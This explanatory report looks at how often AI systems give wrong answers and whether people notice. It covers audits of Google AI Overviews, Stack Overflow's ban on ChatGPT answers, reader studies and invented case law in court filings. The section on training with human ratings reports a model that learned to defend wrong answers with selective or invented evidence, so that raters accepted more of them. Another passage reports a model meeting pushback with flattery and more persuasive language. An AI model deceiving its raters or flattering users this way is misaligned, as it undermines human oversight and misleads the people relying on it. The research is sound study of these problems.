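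An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it got something else wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date. When the main answer was wrong, the citations didn't always help. One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the right year is 1986. Of its three sources, a Facebook post didn't give the year, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987. Another overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him.

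A person checked a small sample of the judge models' decisions, and Oumi used the error rates from this check in its estimates. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small and contains no inaccurate overviews, on which HallOumi might have done worse. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits from publicity about unsupported claims.

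Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" and objected, among other things, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. OpenAI's own check found such faults in 2.8% of cases. If the same share of the overviews were affected, these faults would account for about a third of the 9% error rate. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version that Google prefers.

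Google's other objection, that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", is stronger. SimpleQA is hard by design, and its questions are far more obscure than ordinary searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that Oumi had no comparison with ordinary search results. People who read web pages also pick up false information, and may get fewer answers right without the overviews. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without a search engine, so search seems to help a great deal.

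### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used software to collect trending queries in 19 categories from Google Trends every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and submit them to Google from a fresh browser in the United States. Of 55,393 queries, 13.7% produced an overview. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

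A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source states it directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | A source supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The sources disagree with each other | 1.4% |
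| Incorrect | A source contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No source mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers call unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one source, and for 7.0% the software found nothing in the sources on the point. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. An overview about the Coachella festival named a ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned.

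Two people checked 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two labels were too favorable. In a separate check, the model rarely distorted a claim when splitting up an overview, but it missed about 17% of the facts. The audit therefore provides little evidence about those facts, which may be better or worse supported than the rest.

The 11.0% is probably too high for some kinds of query. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, because most were about the weather. The overviews took temperatures from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the software read the cited pages, sometimes days later. The researchers also didn't read cited posts on Facebook, YouTube and other social media. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is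 generous, so the true share is likely between the two figures.

Xu and colleagues checked whether sources supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The glue recipe would have passed if the software had been able to read Reddit, because a source there recommended glue. Health had the highest rate of support of any category, 94.8%, only a few months after the Guardian's findings. Google may have improved its health answers by then, but the audit would also have missed the problem with the liver tests, because it didn't check whether an overview left out a warning that a patient needed.

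The audit also casts some doubt on Google's statement that top web results back up its overviews. On average, 29.8% of the websites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. These sites were slightly more credible than the cited sites that did appear, so their absence isn't a sign of poor sources. But someone who scrolls past an overview to the ordinary results may never see the pages it cites.

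### Why the support figures differ

News reports about the two audits can give very different impressions, because a reader may see "39%" for one and "89%" for the other. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Oumi's 39% is the share of whole overviews that had a correct answer and no unsupported claim. The 89% from Xu and colleagues is the share of single claims with support. The figures are closer when they measure the same thing:

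| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims supported | 67% | 89% |
| Whole overviews fully supported | 44% of those with a correct answer | 42% |
| Correct answer to the question | 91% | Not tested |

An overview fails if even one of its claims is unsupported, and the overviews in the larger audit had about 13 claims each. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews would have passed (0.89 to the power of 13). In fact, 42% passed, so the unsupported claims must have been concentrated in some overviews.

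The remaining gap, between 67% and 89% of claims, is probably mainly due to the groups checking different text. Oumi compared each claim only with the passages Google linked to, while Xu and colleagues checked each cited page in full. Suppose an overview gives a singer's birthplace and links to a paragraph about her first album. If her birthplace appears at the top of the same page, the claim fails Oumi's test but passes Xu and colleagues'. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside the linked passages.

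Oumi's method better reflects what a reader finds by following a link and looking only at the passage it leads to, while the other better reflects what a patient reader could confirm. The queries also differed. Oumi asked about obscure facts, while half of the trending queries were about sports, which usually get plenty of recent news coverage. The judge models may also have differed in strictness. Neither audit ran the other's judge on its own overviews, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

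### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times article also claimed that Google provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation behind this is simple. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and a year has 8,760 hours. If $a$ is the share of searches that show an overview and $e$ is the share of overviews that are wrong, then

$$\text{wrong overviews per hour} = \frac{5\times10^{12}}{8{,}760}\cdot a\cdot e \approx 571\text{ million}\cdot a\cdot e$$

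With an error rate of 9%, this comes to 51 million inaccurate answers an hour, assuming every search shows an overview. TechSpot gives 57 million because it rounds the error rate up to 10%. If overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, as they did for the trending queries, the result is about 7 million. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, reports up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which matches the formula if half of all searches show an overview.

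Seven million is more plausible than 51 million, because many searches don't produce an overview. Both figures are only estimates, though. The 9% comes from questions chosen to be difficult, and the error rate on ordinary ones may be much lower. The 13.7% comes from trending queries, which are often just the names of teams or celebrities, and the rate for all searches could be well above or below it. Multiplying the two also assumes that overviews are wrong equally often on both kinds of query. The 9% covers only the main answer, so an overview that gives the right age but the wrong date of death doesn't count as an error.

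Google has the records to check a random sample of the overviews people see, but outside researchers have to choose their own queries. Even an accurate count of wrong overviews would not measure how many people were misled, since some readers skip the overview and others already know the answer.

### Fewer readers at the source

In fine print below each overview, Google tells people to double-check it. The easiest way is to open a source, and overviews make people less likely to do so. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a browser extension that randomly gave people either the usual Google Search or a version without overviews. According to PPC Land, the experiment had 1,065 participants, all using Chrome on a desktop computer. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without any click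 rose by 34.5%. Overviews did not make people more satisfied with their searches.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the overviews must have caused the change. The result may not hold for phones, where an overview may not show any sources until the user taps "Show more" (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). That study used browsing records from March 2025 and also found that people were more likely to end their session after a search with an overview. Some of them had what they needed, and others may have left with a false answer.

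A reader who opens the source can notice that the page contradicts the overview, or that the advice comes from a joke. With 39.8% fewer clicks, fewer people can notice such errors and report them. The experiment didn't measure how many errors people noticed, so the size of this effect is unknown. It may be small if most people who click want more detail and don't compare the page with the overview.

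Users can spot some errors without clicking a link. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview told him there were "no credible reports" of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding that death appeared directly below the overview, and Punwasi had just read a news story about it. Someone asking about an unfamiliar medical test usually has no such reason to doubt the answer.

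When a reader reports an error in an overview, others may be unable to reproduce it, because Google can write a different overview each time someone enters the same query. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days and found that only 0.06% of pairs had identical text and 0.24% cited exactly the same pages. A correct overview on a later day is therefore weak evidence that the report was mistaken.

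In the health cases, Google removed answers after the Guardian published its findings, not because patients complained. Health groups, charities and professionals had raised concerns before the newspaper investigated, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. These outsiders knew the correct advice and deliberately searched for errors. Large audits are harder to carry out because Google tries to block automated searches. Oumi used software that hides the signs of automation, and Xu and colleagues used software that typed each query one character at a time, with random pauses.

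## Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers and whether readers notice errors

On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, readers who spot a mistake can report it and leave a warning for the next reader. Readers of an AI Overview can report a mistake to Google but can't leave a warning. In December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned answers written with it. The answers looked right but were often wrong, and people were posting them faster than anyone could check them.

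### Votes and comments

Stack Overflow readers vote answers up or down, and upvotes earn the writer reputation points. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Readers can also comment under an answer, for example to note that a solution no longer works as of version 3 of some software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). Because of comments like this, a wrong answer can stay online for years and do fairly little harm.

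Stack Overflow left outdated answers uncorrected long before ChatGPT. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied answers that no longer worked or had become bad advice, such as those recommending an outdated security protocol. More than half of these were probably already obsolete when they were posted. Only 20.5% were updated after someone noticed the problem, so the researchers advise people to read the comments as well as the answer.

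### Seconds to post, minutes to check

According to its announcement, Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers mainly because they had a high error rate, typically looked as if they might be good, and were very easy to produce. Many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Thousands arrived within days, and it often took an expert's close reading to tell that one was bad.

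One user replying to the announcement estimated that an answer takes a few seconds to generate and minutes to check. Another user had noticed long-standing members who used to write only a few answers and were now posting more than 50 in less than a day. If, for example, posting an answer takes 30 seconds and checking it takes 10 minutes, 50 answers would take the poster 25 minutes and the checkers more than eight hours.

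Bad answers from people had been quicker to reject. They usually lack an explanation or are poorly written, as the same user pointed out, so an experienced reader may need only a minute for each. At that rate, weeding out 100 bad human answers takes an hour and 40 minutes, while 100 bad generated answers would take almost 17 hours at 10 minutes each.

The company also raised the minimum wait between answers from three minutes to 30 for members with fewer than 125 reputation points. In the example above, a newcomer posting non-stop for an hour could previously create 200 minutes of checking, and now only 20. But the limit didn't apply to established members, and it held back honest newcomers. One commenter objected that making people wait doesn't make them verify anything.

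A ban saves far more time because moderators no longer have to show that each answer is wrong. If they conclude that someone is pasting in generated text, they can deal with all 50 answers together. According to the announcement, moderators needed to deal with "users, rather than individual posts". Under Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, the site will also likely take back any reputation earned from such answers, which removes much of the incentive to post them.

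Other communities considered asking posters to check their own answers. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on the Python programming language's forum, one member had drafted a rule requiring people to check the basic accuracy of any text they didn't write themselves. This seems fairer to careful ChatGPT users than a ban, but somebody still has to find the errors to enforce it.

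### The moderators' strike

The ban was at first "temporary", because the few moderators on duty that weekend didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. Users voted overwhelmingly for the ban, and the company left the decision to each site in its network. But in one of the most popular replies to the announcement, a user asked how anyone could tell whether a particular answer came from ChatGPT.

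In late May 2023, Stack Exchange Inc., the company that runs Stack Overflow, told moderators to stop removing answers and suspending users merely because the text seemed generated. It argued that detection software was unreliable and that honest users were being punished. Moderators replied that the instruction made the ban almost impossible to enforce, and on 5 June many of them went on strike, leaving spam and complaints to pile up. The strike ended in early August, after the two sides agreed on which signs of generated text moderators could act on.

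The company's concern about false accusations was reasonable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are generated and a moderator correctly identifies 80% of each kind. The moderator catches 80 generated answers but also wrongly flags 180 human-written ones. Moderators could do better by looking at everything a person had posted, since 50 polished answers in a day are much stronger evidence than one.

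### The Purdue study

The moderators based the ban on experience and had not measured how often ChatGPT was wrong or how often readers noticed. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), a study from Purdue University, measured both. The researchers put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They chose popular and obscure questions, some posted before ChatGPT's release and some after, and compared each reply with the accepted human answer, documentation and other sources.

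The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's replies. They counted a reply as incorrect if it contained even one false statement, so some of these replies may still have solved the problem. The study gives no error rate for the human answers, which were part of the standard for judging the replies. ChatGPT did worse on questions posted after its release (58% incorrect) than on older ones (47%), and worse on obscure questions than on popular ones. The researchers think this is because its training data contained less about the newer and more obscure topics.

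Most of the mistakes would have been hard to see at a glance. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports when someone tries to run the program. Another 48% were logic errors, and 39% involved misusing a function or inventing one. ChatGPT also misinterpreted many questions. When someone asked why the "file upload area" on a web page wasn't working, ChatGPT explained file paths and server settings, but the fault was in the page's upload button.

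To test whether readers notice errors, Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 programmers, 11 of them students. Each had 20 minutes and saw a human answer and a ChatGPT answer to the same question, in random order and identical formatting. They could run the code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

The participants failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. Much of that 77% reflects the sample, since five of the eight ChatGPT answers (63%) were wrong. Still, there is no sign that participants preferred ChatGPT more often when it was correct. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical, thorough explanations had misled them.

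Readers were much better at telling who had written an answer than at noticing errors, and identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time. This supports the moderators' approach of looking for generated text instead of errors, although the readers chose between two answers, which is easier than judging one alone.

The study had twelve participants, mostly from a university, which is too few for precise percentages. The researchers found no link between expertise in a topic and overlooking errors, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. The 52% error rate is long out of date, since current models are far better at programming. The finding that readers overlook errors may last longer, because these participants knew to look for mistakes and had tools to check, and people in the middle of their work probably check less.

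### What readers believe and what the model has calculated

Programmers in the Purdue study could test an answer by running its code, but participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were meant to rely only on the model's text and their own knowledge. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on school and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The participants separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own scores did.

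On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models. The choice of questions may be part of the reason. The researchers picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only about half right, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect better.

The participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's. They kept the model's choice in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People without the relevant knowledge therefore did slightly worse by overruling the model than by following it. Their deference was not foolish, but it meant that they corrected very few errors.

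A further experiment found that longer explanations raised people's trust without helping them spot errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People's AUROC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

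### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Votes on Stack Overflow record what people approve of, and developers train models on similar records. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites an earlier experiment in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write long, lower-quality answers. The paper's own experiments measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model received similar training.

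For the question-answering part, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each rater saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Training on human approval barely changed how often the model was right. But on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training on a different set of human preferences raised that share from 46.7% to 70.2%.

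The raters' comments help explain the change. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Ten programming students who judged generated code also made more errors after the model's training. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

The time limit forced the raters to rely on the model's argument, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. With more time the raters would probably have caught more errors, but people who rate hundreds of answers a day don't have more time either. The models were also small and are now old. Developers can replace some raters with judge models, which also make mistakes.

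### Automation bias

Many people in these experiments couldn't have known the right answer, but automation bias also affects people who could. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and check it too little, especially when the system is usually right.

Researchers first documented it among trained professionals. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay he credits partly to ChatGPT and other AI tools, describes pilots who followed a false cockpit alert although their instruments contradicted it, and physicians who changed a correct diagnosis after consulting decision-support software. A Stanford researcher told the news site Axios in 2019 that doctors in his study had followed a model's advice "even when it was pretty clearly wrong in some cases" (*In AI we trust — too much*). Indonesian investigators blamed the January 2021 crash of a Sriwijaya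 Air plane, which killed 62 people, on a faulty autothrottle and the pilots' failure to monitor the aircraft themselves, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*.

Users can miss more errors after a system becomes more accurate, because they may check fewer of its answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and its users check 80% of its answers and catch every error in those they check. On average, they miss two errors. A new version gets only 4 in 100 wrong, but the users now rarely find an error and check just 25% of the answers, so they miss three. If they had kept checking 80%, they would have missed fewer than one.

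Users may be right to check less. If each check takes five minutes, finding one error takes 50 minutes on average with the old version and 125 with the new one. That much checking may be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a film's release date. Stein accepts that checking less is often efficient, but he worries that a small business owner who can't read the formulas in a generated spreadsheet has nothing to compare them with, whereas a pilot can compare instruments.

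Recent evidence on language models is consistent with this, although some of it is anecdotal. Le and Kunz attributed unchecked output mainly to a lack of accountability, so people may check more if someone will notice when they don't. Axios reported in May 2026 that a book about AI and truth contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and that a reporter who covered AI had lost his job for publishing invented quotes. Both writers knew the subject well. Lawyers have made the same mistake with invented court cases.

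Objecting to a model's answer may not help. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged output they believed was wrong. The more they pushed back, the more persuasive language the model's replies contained, including flattery. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, other programmers may agree with someone who doubts an answer.

A Yale study from the same month found a better result among first-year medical students, who used AI-generated drafts to revise their own clinical notes. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students' notes generally stayed as good as before. The students had written their own notes before seeing the drafts, which probably made the gaps easier to notice.

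### Designs that helped readers

A standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. Kabir and colleagues considered ChatGPT's one-line warning insufficient and wanted each answer to come with its own level of uncertainty, which experiments suggest would help.

Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their trust accordingly. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence score, to estimate what would happen if it always did. In those cases, readers' estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

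*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of designs on 525 online workers. A system answered real Google queries from Wikipedia, and the workers accepted or rejected each answer. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers picked questions so that the system was right exactly half the time, so a worker who accepted every answer would make the correct decision 50% of the time.

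| What the worker got with the answer | Correct decisions, spoken | Correct decisions, on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Calibrated confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and the source sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and the source paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Confidence alone gave a large improvement, and adding a sentence from the source improved results further. A whole paragraph worked well on screen but poorly when read aloud, probably because listeners can't skip back and forth. This is a problem for voice assistants, where people have the least opportunity to check anything.

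Longer text on screen helped workers in the study by González and colleagues, while longer explanations didn't help in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, probably because the text came from different sources. González and colleagues showed workers a passage that existed before the question and might not support the answer. A language model writes its explanation to go with its answer, so the two tend to agree whether or not the answer is correct.

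The figures make the design look somewhat better than it is. The researchers left out questions where the system was right but the passage didn't justify its answer, and workers with money at stake on every question have more reason to concentrate than ordinary users. The workers still got about a quarter of their decisions wrong.

### From public questions to private chats

Programmers have since taken most of their questions elsewhere. Cornelißen gives these monthly totals of new questions on Stack Overflow, from the site's public database:

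| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly number of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT existed, which many users blame on the site's habit of closing questions quickly and treating beginners harshly. It then fell by another 99% in under four years. The true decline is probably even steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and those from older months have had more time to be deleted.

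The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In the company's next survey, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 16% said they visited it more to check the source of an AI answer. The 16% figure is probably too high for developers as a whole, since people who never visit Stack Overflow are less likely to have filled in the survey.

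Stack Overflow argues its business has changed but isn't dying. It says developers now ask more advanced questions and its archive helps train AI models and make them more reliable (statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). Its dealings with AI companies have angered some contributors. After it announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, it banned users who deleted their own answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training data (*Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*).

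Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) shows that the ban on generated answers was still in force in July 2026, with ChatGPT's low rate of correct answers still listed as a reason. That reason is much weaker than in 2022, but generated answers are still quicker to post than to check, at least when people do the checking. The company is now testing a separate service, Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share and verify solutions.

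Public question-and-answer sites may have fewer people left to correct answers. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by researchers at Beijing Normal University. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while committed regulars mostly stayed. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors found instead that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Even if regulars stay, a site that loses its newcomers will eventually run short of experts.

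A private chat is usually better for the person asking, because the answer comes in seconds and nobody closes the question as a duplicate, but that person can't learn from other people's corrections. Suppose 1,000 programmers get the same wrong answer and 5% of them notice. If one in ten of those who notice comments on a public page, the first warning appears after about 200 readers on average, early enough for the other 800 to see it. In private chats, about 50 people notice the error, but the other 950 never hear from them.

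Future models may also give worse answers, because models learn much about programming from public questions and answers, and people now write very few of these about new software. Models can also learn from documentation and code, but Cornelißen considers it an open question whether that will be enough. He advises teams to write down any solution that took more than five minutes to get from a chatbot, to double-check answers that depend on a software version, and to ask questions about open-source projects on their public forums, where others can still correct the answers.

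## Invented cases in court filings

A wrong answer in a private chat usually reaches one person, but if a lawyer copies it into a court filing, it also reaches an opponent looking for mistakes and a judge who has to rule on the argument. In the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca, a New York lawyer cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what happened in detail.

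### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused ("tolled") the deadline.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". These requests presupposed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT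 made some up.

The invented cases had names, docket numbers and the names of real judges. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, starts with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then describes Anish Varghese, who was alive but had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Another cites itself as precedent. Schwartz had only excerpts of the cases when he wrote the filing. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed it, checked the style but read none of the cases.

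Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support Mata's argument. Castel searched too, with the same result, and ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz had looked for Varghese and failed to find it, but he prepared an affidavit with excerpts from ChatGPT attached, and LoDuca signed it. Schwartz didn't admit where the cases came from until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply.

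In June 2023, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. His order didn't require anyone to notify OpenAI, though the company almost certainly learned of the case from the publicity.

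### Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer

Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. His first affidavit suggested that he got this answer before he submitted the cases to the court, but he later said that he asked only after Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer was false.

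The reply was poor evidence of whether the case was real. ChatGPT wrote it from the same learned patterns that had produced the case, and the invented case was already in the conversation. Whatever made the model likely to write Varghese probably also made it likely to answer "yes".

Suppose half of a lawyer's citations are invented, and a chatbot confirms 95% of the real ones and 90% of the invented ones. Its confirmation raises the chance that a citation is real only from 50% to 51%. A database search that finds 99% of real cases and wrongly appears to find 1% of invented ones would raise the chance to 99%. A chatbot that searches such a database before replying can also be a good check, because its answer depends on more than its memory.

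### Looking up a case and reading it

An American case citation gives the volume and page where a decision is printed. ChatGPT cited Varghese as "925 F.3d 1339", which means page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. A different case, J.D. v. Azar, is on that page, so the citation is certainly wrong. A failed search by name is weaker evidence, because databases have gaps and courts leave some decisions unpublished. Schwartz testified that he thought this might explain why he couldn't find Varghese, but it is a poor explanation for a case supposedly printed in the Federal Reporter.

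Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, but it doesn't establish whether a real case supports the claim. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case that doesn't support the claim still passes a database search, and a quick skim may even confirm that it deals with a related area of law. Somebody has to read the decision to find the error. In the Mata filing, too, nearly all the real cases failed to support the points Schwartz cited them for.

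In Leiske v. Kidd, a 2026 dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the plaintiffs' brief cited only real cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the defendants told the court in January that the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using an AI tool and filed a corrected brief. He had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

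Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the cases himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm because of its safeguards. His clients still won the fee dispute, so a brief can misstate the law even when its side has a good case.

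Penalties for misdescribing real law can be much larger. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a Chicago-area court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and a law firm $49,500 after finding 14 misrepresented legal propositions in one brief.

### Testing commercial legal research tools

Schwartz used a general chatbot, but legal publishers sell tools that search their own databases before a language model writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for one of these. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

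The researchers, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned particular courts or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. Another grader repeated 48 of the judgements without seeing the originals, and the two sets matched 85% of the time.

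An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes correct answers that cite the wrong case. Refusals and answers that cited nothing for their main points counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
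| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working from memory. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same error rate in the table, but about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were hallucinated (17 out of 37), against 21% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI could search only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which explains why so many of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, so they had more room for at least one mistake.

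Most of the examples in the study involve real cases. Westlaw's tool described a Supreme Court decision, Robers v. United States, as holding the opposite of what it held. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real opinion by another judge. The link worked, so a lawyer who only looked up the citation would have found nothing wrong.

The publishers and the researchers disagreed about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis said it had promised "not perfection", only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Magesh and colleagues replied that, by this standard, a tool could cite the same famous case in every answer and never hallucinate. Their broader definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs the case to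 support the argument, but it means that the 17% and 33% are not rates of invented cases.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the researchers had published their first results. The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, so the figures don't describe current products. The researchers also included questions designed to mislead the tools, which ordinary users may rarely ask.

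Tools built for legal work still cause trouble in court. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes United States v. Farris, an April 2026 case in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### Counting the cases that courts caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about such errors in April 2025. By late November 2026 his database had 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common error in the entries up to December 2025, but that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

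Vaquill analysed the database in October, when it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer cases led to a professional sanction.

For 466 of those 587 cases, the entry doesn't identify the AI tool, so the company that made it can't learn from the entry that its product was at fault. Some lawyers may not have opened a chatbot at all. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian article about an English prosecutor who cited an invented case that reportedly came from an AI response to an internet search.

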